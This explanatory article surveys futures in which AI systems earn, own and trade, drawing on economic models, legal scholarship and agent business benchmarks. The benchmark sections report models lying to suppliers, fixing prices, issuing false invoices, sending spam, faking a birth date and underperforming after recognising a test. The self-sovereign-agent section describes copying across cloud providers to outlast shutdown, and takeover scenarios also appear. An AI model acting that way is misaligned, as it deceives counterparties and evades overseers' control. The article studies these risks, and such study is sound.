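# Long-run futures in which advanced AI systems become economic agents

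## What is an AI economic agent, and which futures have been described?

An AI economic agent is an AI system that earns, owns, makes contracts and invests to pursue its own goals, not only to serve someone else's. Economists, philosophers and legal scholars use the idea to consider what would happen in the very long run to wages, property, government and the human share of the world's wealth if machines took part in the economy as people and companies do now. Their answers range from peaceful trade under shared laws to human extinction. All of these futures depend on AI becoming capable enough, and on societies either letting it hold property or failing to prevent it.

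### Acting for someone else and acting on one's own account

Economists use "agent" for anything that chooses among options according to its preferences. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the standard version, expected utility theory, which AI research shares with economics. Each action open to the agent resembles a lottery ticket with possible outcomes C₁ to Cₖ, whose probabilities p₁ to pₖ add up to 1. The agent attaches a number, its utility U, to every outcome and takes the action for which the sum

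p₁U(C₁) + p₂U(C₂) + … + pₖU(Cₖ)

is largest. The formula leaves open what the agent wants. It fits a shopper, a firm or a chess program. Naudé notes that a consumer of this kind will pursue money as a step towards other things, because not every basket of goods is affordable. The same reasoning covers a machine with almost any aim that costs something to reach.

That notion is not enough here, since a chess program has an objective but owns nothing. It also matters on whose account the system acts. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite an instruction that a user might one day give: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. If a system did this for a client, the stake, the profit and any debts would be the client's, and the client could take the money out and switch the system off. If it made the same trades on its own account, the $900,000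 gain would belong to the system, which would decide whether to buy computing power with it, lend it or hire somebody.

The difference matters in practice when something goes wrong. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib first consider an AI that faithfully serves a human principal, the person it acts for. Courts can influence this AI by punishing the principal, because the AI will try to help the principal avoid punishment. That would not work for an AI with private goals, so Goldstein and Salib would give it legal rights and duties of its own. This would require much new law, starting with a way to decide which of many possible copies holds the rights.

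Some systems fall between these two cases. Hadfield and Koh describe "proxy consumers", AI systems that recommend or buy things for people, and doubt that a proxy can ever match its client's wishes exactly. A designer cannot write down everything a person wants, just as two firms cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. The client may end up with a worse basket of goods, and if many proxies err in the same direction, for instance by favouring one marketplace, prices can stop reflecting what people want. Errors that are independent and average out to zero do not have this effect in a large market. A proxy that persistently errs in one direction behaves a little as though it had a goal of its own, though it is still legally a tool. Having goals of one's own is therefore a matter of degree, and Hadfield and Koh report a dispute over whether current language models have stable preferences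 at all. Ownership is usually clearer, because an account has a named holder.

### Wages, rent, capital and legal personality

A wage is payment for work. Capital is the stock of things people have made to produce other things, such as machines, buildings, software and computer chips, and its owners earn profit or interest on it. Rent, in the economist's sense, is income from owning something scarce that nobody can easily make more of, such as land. A rentier is someone who lives on income from capital or scarce property instead of work.

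In a data centre, the technicians earn wages, the company that bought the chips earns a return on capital, and the farmer who leased out the site collects rent. An AI system running on those chips might keep the books for a paying customer. If the company owns the system, the fee is part of the company's return on capital, even though an accountant once earned a salary for the same work. If the system is an economic agent, it earns the fee as a wage, pays the company for computing power, much as a worker pays for food and housing, and saves what is left.

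To save anything in its own name, an AI system would need legal personality, which is the capacity in law to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies already have it. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes how machines might get similar rights, according to Derek Sivers's reading notes on the book. If a self-driving car causes an accident, the law might hold the car itself liable and require it to carry insurance. A machine that can hold an insurance policy might also be allowed to hold money and property. No law would then stop computers from making money, and if they became better investors than people, they could end up owning most of the economy. Tegmark adds that corporations, which are also non-human, already own most of it.

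Corporations are a good legal comparison because they show that an owner need not be a human being. The economic comparison is weaker, because a company's profits go to shareholders and its decisions are made by directors, nearly all of whom ultimately are people or represent people. An AI system with legal personality could operate without any person receiving its profits or making its decisions.

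### Four ways to own AI

Much therefore depends on who owns the AI. Some writers fear gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture without any takeover. Goldstein and Salib object that these writers say little about ownership, and that democratic politics might look extremely different under each of four ownership arrangements.

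In one arrangement, a government owns a single dominant AI system, and the income goes straight to the treasury. The closest comparison today is a Gulf state that owns its oil and needs only a few citizens to extract and sell it. In another arrangement, a handful of companies produce similar systems and compete fiercely. Shareholders collect the profits, customers gain from low prices, and the state has to raise its share through taxes.

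Ownership could also spread much further. If cheap models nearly as good as the best can do most of the valuable work, households and small firms can own the AI they use, which makes them more like a farmer with a tractor than an employee. Lastly, billions of capable AI agents might own themselves and sell their labour to buy energy and computing power.

Only the self-owning systems are economic agents as defined here. Under the other arrangements AI is capital, however intelligent, and raises the old questions of how many people own capital and how heavily the state taxes it. Goldstein and Salib add that ownership depends partly on policy. A state that taxes AI income and pays the revenue out to ordinary people also gives them money to buy their own AI.

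### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Tegmark's book also describes twelve futures, often called "aftermath" scenarios, which differ in whether anyone builds superintelligence (general intelligence far beyond the human level) and in who is in charge afterwards. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised them for the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark was president of the institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

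In "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs (human-machine hybrids), uploads (people whose minds run as software) and superintelligences live together in peace because of property rights. Land becomes very valuable compared with manufactured goods, so even a person who wants nothing to do with the new technology can lease a small plot to the machines and live on the income. Of the twelve scenarios, only this one clearly shows AI systems as owners alongside people, and it depends on far more capable machines continuing to respect human titles to property. In "egalitarian utopia", the inhabitants abolish property and receive a guaranteed income. Conn's summary names humans, cyborgs and uploads among them but no superintelligence. In "enslaved god", humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth, for good or ill depending on who the humans are. The AI is something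 like property in this scenario, which is close to the arrangement in which a government owns one dominant system.

A larger group of scenarios involves central rule. In "benevolent dictator" an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve. Tegmark imagines it dividing the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including religious ones and a "traditional" sector where people grow their own food, with a few universal rules such as a ban on harming others. In "gatekeeper" the AI interferes only as much as needed to prevent a second superintelligence, so people keep their helper robots, but technological progress is permanently limited. In "protector god" an almost all-powerful AI intervenes to make people happier, but so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. In "zookeeper" an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like caged animals and lament their fate. In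 "1984" a human surveillance state, rather than an AI, rules and permanently bans certain kinds of AI research.

In the "reversion" scenario, humanity returns to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish and so never builds superintelligence. According to Sivers's notes, Tegmark held that only a global totalitarian state could enforce a broad renunciation of technology, since any nation or group that broke ranks would gradually gain the wealth and power to take over. If he was right, "reversion" would need something very like the "1984" scenario to keep it in place.

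In the remaining three scenarios, humans die out. In "conquerors" the AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method people do not understand. In "descendants" AIs replace humanity more gently, with a worldwide one-child policy and such good treatment that the last generations regard the machines as worthy children. In "self-destruction" humanity kills itself, for example through nuclear war or engineered disease, before anyone builds superintelligence.

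The list is incomplete as a guide to economic futures because it deals mostly with who rules. It has no scenario for a world shaped by competition in which nobody rules, or for the ordinary cases in which several companies or millions of households own the AI. The closest scenario is a "libertarian utopia" gone wrong, where nothing stops an owner from making copies of itself until its resources barely support them all, and people without property may not survive.

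Goldstein and Salib have since described shared law on a far larger scale, in a civilisation of biological and artificial members spread over much of the reachable universe. It allocates resources through markets and governs itself democratically. Some planets are nearly independent, but they sit within a hierarchy of federations. The more territory a federation covers, the weaker its rules, and the widest agreements cover little more than basic rules for peaceful relations. Goldstein and Salib offer this as an illustration of what markets and democracy could look like in the far future, and they expect the goods the economy supplies to be almost unrecognisable.

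Tegmark also invited readers to say which of the twelve societies they would prefer. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, charted the answers of the first 14,866 people, and the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) says the survey drew over 50,000 people that year. The respondents were people who came across an online invitation tied to a book about superintelligence and cared enough to answer, so their preferences are a poor guide to what the public wants. A national survey of 2,000 US adults, in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is better evidence on public opinion, though the institute campaigns for regulation. Three-quarters of those adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, and a majority did not support building human-level AI until it is provably safe and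 controllable. This suggests some appetite for restraint but does not show which long-run society people would choose.

### Two shared premises

Most of these futures assume that AI comes to outperform people at nearly all work, cheaply enough that employers have little reason to hire a human. They also assume that the economy keeps growing until it could keep everyone in comfort without most people working. The exceptions are the scenarios in which nobody builds superintelligence.

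Serious critics have doubted the premise about work. In 2022, Naudé called the sudden arrival of superintelligence "still science fiction" and listed Noam Chomsky, Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker among the critics of the idea. He argued that because AI systems maximise expected utility, they belong in "small worlds", meaning narrow settings where a designer can specify the possible outcomes and their probabilities. That argument is less convincing now, because by 2025 Hadfield and Koh were describing commercial systems that accept a general instruction, then form a plan and carry it out with little supervision.

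Futures in which everyone lives off property or public support require AI to do nearly all work, which is a much stronger claim than that it will do a great deal of work. Goldstein and Salib point out that if people keep an advantage in even a few sectors, including those where customers simply prefer a human, those sectors may grow as a share of the economy.

Even modest growth compounds into a large increase over centuries. At 3 per cent a year, a rate that rich countries have experienced, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries. Tegmark puts the ultimate physical limit of computation about 33 orders of magnitude above the technology of 2017, or roughly 110 doublings. At one doubling every two years, computing would reach that limit in about 220 years. Rapid exponential growth can therefore last for centuries but not indefinitely, and scenarios set thousands of years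 ahead must at some point do without it.

Growth also does not guarantee that people share in it. If the population, human or artificial, grows as fast as output, the average member gets no richer. Hadfield and Koh summarise a harsher result from a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from machines that work as intended. In every stable outcome the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This can happen without the machines having legal personality or a plan. The result depends on buyers failing to tell the two kinds of machine apart, so better inspection would weaken it.

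### Four futures

Which future follows from the two premises depends largely on who can restrain whom, and that depends partly on the speed of change. Tegmark expected a fast rise of AI to make it easier for one party to take over the world, and a slow rise to leave many competing players. A world of many players could settle under a common law of property, or competition could determine its course. Some communities might try to withdraw. The players might also agree on, or submit to, a common authority, up to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top level. These possibilities can overlap, and one may turn into another.

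| Future | What it would look like | Main assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared property law | People and AI agents own, trade and invest under the same rules | AI agents gain more from keeping the law than from taking what people own |
| Unsteered competition | Whoever grows and copies fastest sets the direction, whether or not anyone wants it | No authority or agreement is strong enough to restrain the competitors |
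| Retreat from technology | A community, a country or all humanity does without advanced AI | Those who retreat can hold out against those who do not, or everyone retreats and nobody defects |
| Global governance | A common authority makes and enforces rules for people and AI alike | The strongest powers accept such an authority, or one of them can impose it |

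## How much economic agency do AI systems have today?

By late 2026 AI systems could buy, sell, negotiate and keep accounts, but no known system did all of this on its own behalf and covered its own running costs. Economic agency consists of earning, paying, covering one's own running costs, holding assets, making contracts and having stable goals. AI systems have come furthest with paying. They earn well in simulations but badly in open markets. People and companies still own the assets and make the contracts, because the law does not recognise an AI system as a party.

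### Earning: models in charge of a business

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, and it lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts how employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. In the project's second phase, Anthropic added machines in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared thanks to stronger models and better tools, such as software for keeping customer records. In June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better.

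Petersson has a commercial interest in that verdict, and an office shop has regular customers nearby. Less friendly customers have done more damage. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away all its stock.

Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for one year. It looks for suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that a good strategy could make. Progress has been fast. Andon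 Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for the later Grok 4.7.

Most models went bankrupt running a simulated start-up in CEO-Bench, a Princeton University benchmark described in 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026). Each model starts with $1 million and runs the company for 500 days. It sets prices, budgets and product quality for 26 groups of customers, whose preferences it has to infer from sales, complaints and cancellations. In the best run, Claude Fable 5 finished with $47 million.

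High scores sometimes come with misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. When several models run competing machines at the same location, some also fix prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one such contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Simulated suppliers cannot sue, so these tactics carry less risk in the test than they might in a real market.

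Models can also do worse because they recognise the test. According to 新智元's Chinese-language report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model knew the published paper behind the test, suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

Tests with real money have gone much worse than the simulations. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for every business. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a website and email. The businesses ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026, and all fifteen lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports the results:

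| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Fable found buyers but spent too much to attract them. Its same-day funeral programme business brought in $338 from two sales but lost $503, the largest loss of the fifteen businesses. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4 per cent for a typical business run by humans.

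The losses alone prove little, since few human founders would be in profit after three days either. The contrast with the simulations is more informative, because a simulated vending machine has passing customers from the first day, while a new business has to find its own. All twelve sales came through paid advertisements.

A looser experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had never done, and the experimenters immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Most of the agents chose to sleep for most of the time, one of them for over 40 hours straight.

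Longer trials in physical shops have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a busy first two weeks at a Stockholm café under an AI manager. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco with an AI shopkeeper and a $100,000 budget. By September it had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's summary of a newspaper's visit.

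An AI system could also earn money by working for others, without having to find customers or manage stock. Even at this, the best models fall short of a good employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, an organisation that researches AI progress, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

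### Paying with someone else's money

AI agents that can buy things reached ordinary consumers in 2026. In September OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that compete with Meta's Muse. Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). By December OpenAI had opened the service to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without a prompt, through whatever accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Both Dots and Muse can read emails, calendars and logins (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

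These agents are an early form of the "proxy consumers" that Hadfield and Koh describe. They spend the user's money and have none of their own, so software decides a larger share of spending without changing who owns the money.

AI agents that try to open their own accounts soon run into forms designed for people. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and it filed 21 requests for human help. Neon twice entered an invented date of birth, which Fable refused to do because it regarded this as a false statement about identity. An honest AI system therefore needs a person's help to open an account, unless the website lets it register as an AI.

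### Could an AI system pay for its own computing?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine what it would take for an AI system to do without a sponsor. Their "self-sovereign agent" is a persistent AI system that acquires the resources it needs to keep running and needs no continuing human participation. They describe four levels on the way there. At level 1, a person supplies the accounts and computing power, and can end the agent by switching it off. Level 2 begins when the agent controls its own funds and expects to cover its costs:

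E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. Inference is the cost of running the model, and tools are the outside services the agent uses. Cloud is rented computing and storage, transactions are payment fees, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues cite a recent model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 a week. They also cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A system with both that cost and that income would have about $32 left for everything else. Because the figures come from different systems, they show only that a narrow line of work might break even.

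Results in the business tests seem to depend heavily on the setting. Running GPT-6 Sol through a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in fees, and the model ends the year with $14,428 in simulated money. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, the seven models used about $2,800 of real computing and earned nothing. The losses in Make Me a Million-Bench exclude computing costs, so the models were further from breaking even than the table shows.

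Even a profitable agent at level 2 can disappear if the company hosting it closes its account. At level 3 the agent rents computers from several providers and puts copies of itself on them. Some copies will survive if the agent starts new ones faster than other parties can shut them down. At level 4 it also rewrites its own methods and code as markets and defences change, and tests each revision before adopting it.

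Qu and colleagues call such agents a near-term possibility because the components already exist. An agent needs only a secret key, not a verified human identity, to control a cryptocurrency wallet, and some suppliers of models and cloud computing accept cryptocurrency. They concede that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Today's agents make small errors that accumulate over long tasks, and an agent that modifies itself may lose abilities. Most existing agents with wallets depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of joke cryptocurrencies, which one change in platform policy could end.

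AI agents still depend on people in several ways. A developer builds the agent, launches it and chooses its objective, such as making money or staying in operation. The companies that run the strongest models can refuse service, which would stop an agent that depends on them no matter how many cloud computers it rents. An agent also needs people for physical work, although it can already hire them through some websites.

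Developers also have a reason to keep a share of their agents' income. In one arrangement, every copy of an agent pays into a wallet that the developer can empty. In another, each copy keeps a private wallet and transfers part of its surplus to the developer, much like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect these arrangements to appear earlier than fully independent agents, because they pay the developer.

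### Holding assets and making contracts

An AI system can control a wallet without legally owning what is in it. Legal systems do not treat AI software as an independent actor, as Qu and colleagues note, and usually assign liability to those who develop, deploy or operate it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. Likewise, Andon Labs signed the lease for the Stockholm café, although an AI manages it.

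Some US states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood by statute, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws do not prevent a company from letting software make its decisions.

Companies therefore offer a possible workaround. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's idea of a "zero-member LLC". A limited liability company (LLC) is a common US form of company whose owners are called members. A founder could set one up, write rules that hand its decisions to software, and then leave. The company would own assets and sign contracts without having an owner itself. It is uncertain whether courts would keep recognising a company without members. Fagan also observes that every corporation today relies on human managers' discretion, because nobody can write rules for every change in circumstances.

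Smart contracts, which are programs that release payments automatically when set conditions are met, need no company. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers, collects payment and buys its own computing. The newsletter would keep running even if every record of its owner vanished. It could also escape tax and so undercut rivals that pay tax. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised a related problem, in which one AI agent creates others that nobody asked for and nobody clearly owns.

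Fagan would solve both problems with old property rules. If someone can trace the AI to its creator, the creator owns it and its income. If nobody can, the first person to access the system and take custody of it becomes the owner, and the state could offer a bounty if ownership alone is too small a reward. Under these rules, an AI system that escaped its owner's control would be somewhat like lost property, which the next finder could claim. Some scholars would instead give AI systems property rights of their own, but no legal system has adopted such a proposal.

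### Goals, and exchange among AI agents

In the business tests, the people running the test set the model's goal. The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell the model that it works for a vending company and will be judged only on its final bank balance. Qu and colleagues likewise assume that a developer sets an agent's main objective and that the agent does not rewrite it.

Models differ in how they pursue the same instruction, but their behavior can change with the next version. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its competitive games. Andon Labs found that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. A business whose AI manager received that update would have abruptly changed its conduct, which is hard to reconcile with the manager having lasting goals of its own.

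In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang tested whether AI agents begin to trade when nobody assigns them economic roles. They ran 24 small worlds for up to 25 days, each with six identical agents running on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy", lost 3 units a day and 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it reached zero. Agents could earn new energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Each day there were three, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an automatic checker verified the solutions. The agents could also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy.

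The agents did exchange resources. In the twelve main worlds they made 86 transfers, averaging about 1.6 units, or half a day's upkeep. Of these, 34 went to agents that could not pay the next daily charge, and all but two of those gave the recipient enough to pay it. The agents also made 20 loans across all 24 worlds. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, gave the puzzles to others and later admitted breaking its promise.

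In half of the main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the leader had only a title, and the system assigned puzzles at random. Leaders with real control made their worlds more unequal, by 0.085 (p = 0.025) on a scale that averages inequality in access to work and inequality in energy, where 0 means complete equality. Their worlds also had fewer days when no work was assigned.

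Zhang and Shang compared these results with a world that had no productive work, where the agents made no transfers. This comparison is weak because it rests on a single world and because a limit on model calls stopped all six agents while they still had energy. Extra energy therefore could not have kept them running.

The wording and energy experiments give stronger evidence that the agents were responding to what an action would do in their world, not merely acting out words in their instructions. Removing the instruction to "survive" hardly changed how often agents rescued each other, and replacing political terms with neutral symbols did not end the competition for office. When energy no longer affected survival, transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the four matched worlds. Promises of access to the puzzles became more common, since the puzzles were still scarce.

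The agents may still have been imitating how people respond to scarcity. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of loans, favours and broken election promises, and a good imitator would also stop lending once money had no use. The two model families behaved very differently. GPT worlds accounted for 39 of the 40 transfers that disappeared when energy lost its effect, while DeepSeek worlds accounted for the entire rise in promises. If scarcity alone explained the behaviour, the families should have reacted more alike, so their training probably matters a good deal. To separate the effects of scarcity and imitation, researchers would need agents trained without human accounts of trade and politics.

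## What happens to wages and wealth when workers can be copied?

If a software worker does a job as well as a person and costs little to copy, competition pushes pay for that job towards the cost of running one more copy. Whether a person could live on that pay depends on how scarce computing power, land and energy remain. Economists who have modelled this broadly agree that human wages would shrink to a tiny share of total income if machines could do all work, but they disagree about whether wages would fall in absolute terms. People with enough land or shares could live well without a wage, but everyone else would need a job or support from relatives or the state.

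### Pay when anyone can copy a worker

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considers brain emulations (ems), software copies of particular human brains that think and work as the person would. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who is already an em. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with none of them. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money to buy its own computer and repay the loan from its wages.

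An emulated contract lawyer has a reason to allow another copy of herself as long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest wage she would accept, and every copy adds to the competition. Even if most emulated lawyers refused to be copied, a few willing ones could fill the whole market. Pay would fall to about the lowest wage that any of them accepts, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of the one who accepts it. The same argument applies to any worker that people can copy quickly, including AI systems that resemble no particular human.

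Suppose a copyable worker costs $2 an hour to run, including hardware rent, and the job pays $30. Each copy then yields a surplus of $28 an hour, so more copies appear and pay drops. At $10 the surplus is still $8, and copying remains worthwhile until pay is close to $2. At that wage, a person who needs $5 an hour to live would earn $4,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours but need $10,000. Property worth $120,000 that returns 5 per cent a year would provide the other $6,000.

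Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, is less exact about where pay would settle. He expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs. In the example, that allows pay of up to $8, enough for the person to live on. The relief would be short if cheaper hardware halved the cost every two years, because the upper limit would fall to $4 after the first two.

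Hanson's ems are poor in that they have little to spare, but they need not suffer hunger or sickness, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. He expects ordinary humans to earn no wages and to live much as retirees do now. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but their total wealth rises quickly because the economy doubles every few weeks. A critique on Econlib (2016) therefore calls this a comforting future for humans, whom the robots would "dominate" no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. This comparison applies only to people who already own assets when the change comes.

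Machines have mostly raised wages so far, and Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows how they could keep doing so for a time and then lower them. Jobs complement each other, so when computers do some of them well, the people doing the rest become more valuable. Wages keep rising while machines that could replace people are too expensive to build. Once such machines pay for themselves, investors build more of them until the machines earn no more than other computers. Wages then fall with the price of computers, halving every two years if computer prices do, and could drop below what a human needs. Meanwhile, under assumptions Hanson considers conservative, economic growth rises from about 4 per cent a year to 45 per cent.

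### Humans and machines in the same equations

Economics normally treats people as agents and machines as objects, so a person's use of resources counts as consumption, while spending on a machine counts as investment. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek drops this distinction. His term "artificially intelligent agent" is broader than "economic agent". Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* defines it as a system that acts on its own, senses and affects its surroundings, and pursues goals, so it need not own anything.

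A second presentation, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), describes humans and machines using the same four features. The entries below give an example of each.

| Feature | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Absorb resources | Food and housing | Electricity and repairs |
| Supply a factor of production | Human labour | Machine labour |
| Behave in a describable way | Preferences | Technology, which can be written as if it were preferences |
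| Follow a law of motion | Births and deaths | Building and scrapping |

The law of motion gives the size of each population in the next period:

Lᵢ′ = Gᵢ(xᵢ) × Lᵢ

Here i stands for humans (h) or machines (m), L is the population size adjusted for efficiency, and x is the amount of resources each member absorbs. The growth function G describes how population growth depends on these resources. It equals 1 at the subsistence level s, where the population stays constant, and is greater than 1 above that level.

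A simple version of the model has one product, whose output is

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

T is land, or any other useful input in fixed supply, and α is the share of income that goes to its owners as rent. Aₕ and Aₘ are the productivity of humans and machines. Their labour adds together, so either can replace the other. Because T is fixed, each additional worker of either kind adds less output than the one before. Humans and machines together absorb the whole output.

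To illustrate with the earlier figures, suppose a human needs 5 units and a machine needs 2, both are equally productive, and land earns a fifth of all income. Without machines, the human population grows until each person has exactly 5 units, 4 from wages and 1 from rent.

If we add machines and people keep all the land, the machines multiply until one more would produce only the 2 units it costs. People do the same work, so their wage also falls to 2. There are now five machines for every person, and the extra output raises rent to 3 units per person. Each person still has 5 units, and the land supports about 5.3 times as many people as before, so humans as a group have gained even though the wage has halved. In this example, machines are worth having once they are at least half as productive as people.

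Korinek points out that this outcome could arise under two legal arrangements, one in which people own the machines and one in which the machines are free but own no land and earn just enough to keep running. The numbers are the same in both cases because the benefit goes to whoever owns the scarce input, which is land. If the machines owned all the land instead, a person would earn a wage of 1.6 units and no rent, and the human population would die out.

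The "Malthusian race" begins when machines own part of the land and become steadily more productive. They then have more than they need, so they multiply and bid for more land and energy. Each human worker adds less to output, human incomes fall below subsistence and the human population shrinks. In the general model, the human wage and the number of humans both tend to zero unless one of three conditions holds:

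- people keep all the scarce inputs, so that AI systems own none of them;
- AI systems have no use for any of the scarce inputs that go into goods for humans;
- AI systems need some good that only human labour can help to produce.

The model treats human population growth too mechanically. Populations in rich countries have not grown until incomes fell to subsistence, and a landowning population that stayed small could keep an income well above 5 units. But having fewer children would not protect people without land, because the machines could still multiply.

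The model also implies that an economy doesn't need humans as customers. A machine that buys electricity, spare parts and more machines creates demand just as a shopper does. If machines own everything, they produce for each other and the accounts still balance. Korinek therefore calls it a fallacy that business must collapse once people have no money to spend. This shows that such an economy could function, but not that anyone would build one.

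Korinek suggested in 2018 that large technology companies were an early form of artificially intelligent agent. Darden School of Business reports that these companies absorb ever more resources, including $20 billion for server farms in 2018 alone. The spending is weak evidence for a race between species, since the companies have human shareholders. Korinek's more recent slides, *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026), place the economy between AI that recommends and AI that decides within objectives set by people. Systems that set their own objectives would be a further stage.

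### What could keep human wages up

There may always be some tasks that machines cannot do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, for instance by how much computation a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task humans can. Machines can do the tasks below a certain threshold, which rises as technology improves, and people must do the rest. Production needs all the tasks, so a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

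Automation first raises wages, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. But past a certain point, too many workers compete for too few of those tasks, and the wage drops to what a comparable amount of capital earns. Building more machines for people to work alongside can raise wages again. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how fast capital accumulates relative to the pace of automation.

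If task complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, human wages can rise forever. For example, if machines took over a tenth of the remaining tasks every decade, people would still have about 35 per cent of today's tasks after a century. If too few tasks are very complex, wages eventually collapse even though people always have some tasks left. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save.

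Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 5 years and within 20, the range AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Output grew as much as ten times faster than in a business-as-usual case, but wages collapsed. In another simulation, a burst of automation left a long tail of hard tasks unautomated, and wages collapsed but then recovered. A wage crash would therefore not prove that human labour had permanently lost its value. Over the very long run, however, such a long tail is doubtful, because a human brain has finite computing capacity and so there is presumably a limit to how complex a task it can do.

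Another common reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do ten units of research or four of gardening, and a person can do one unit of research or two of gardening. The AI gives up 2.5 units of research for each unit of gardening, and the person gives up only half a unit, so the person should garden.

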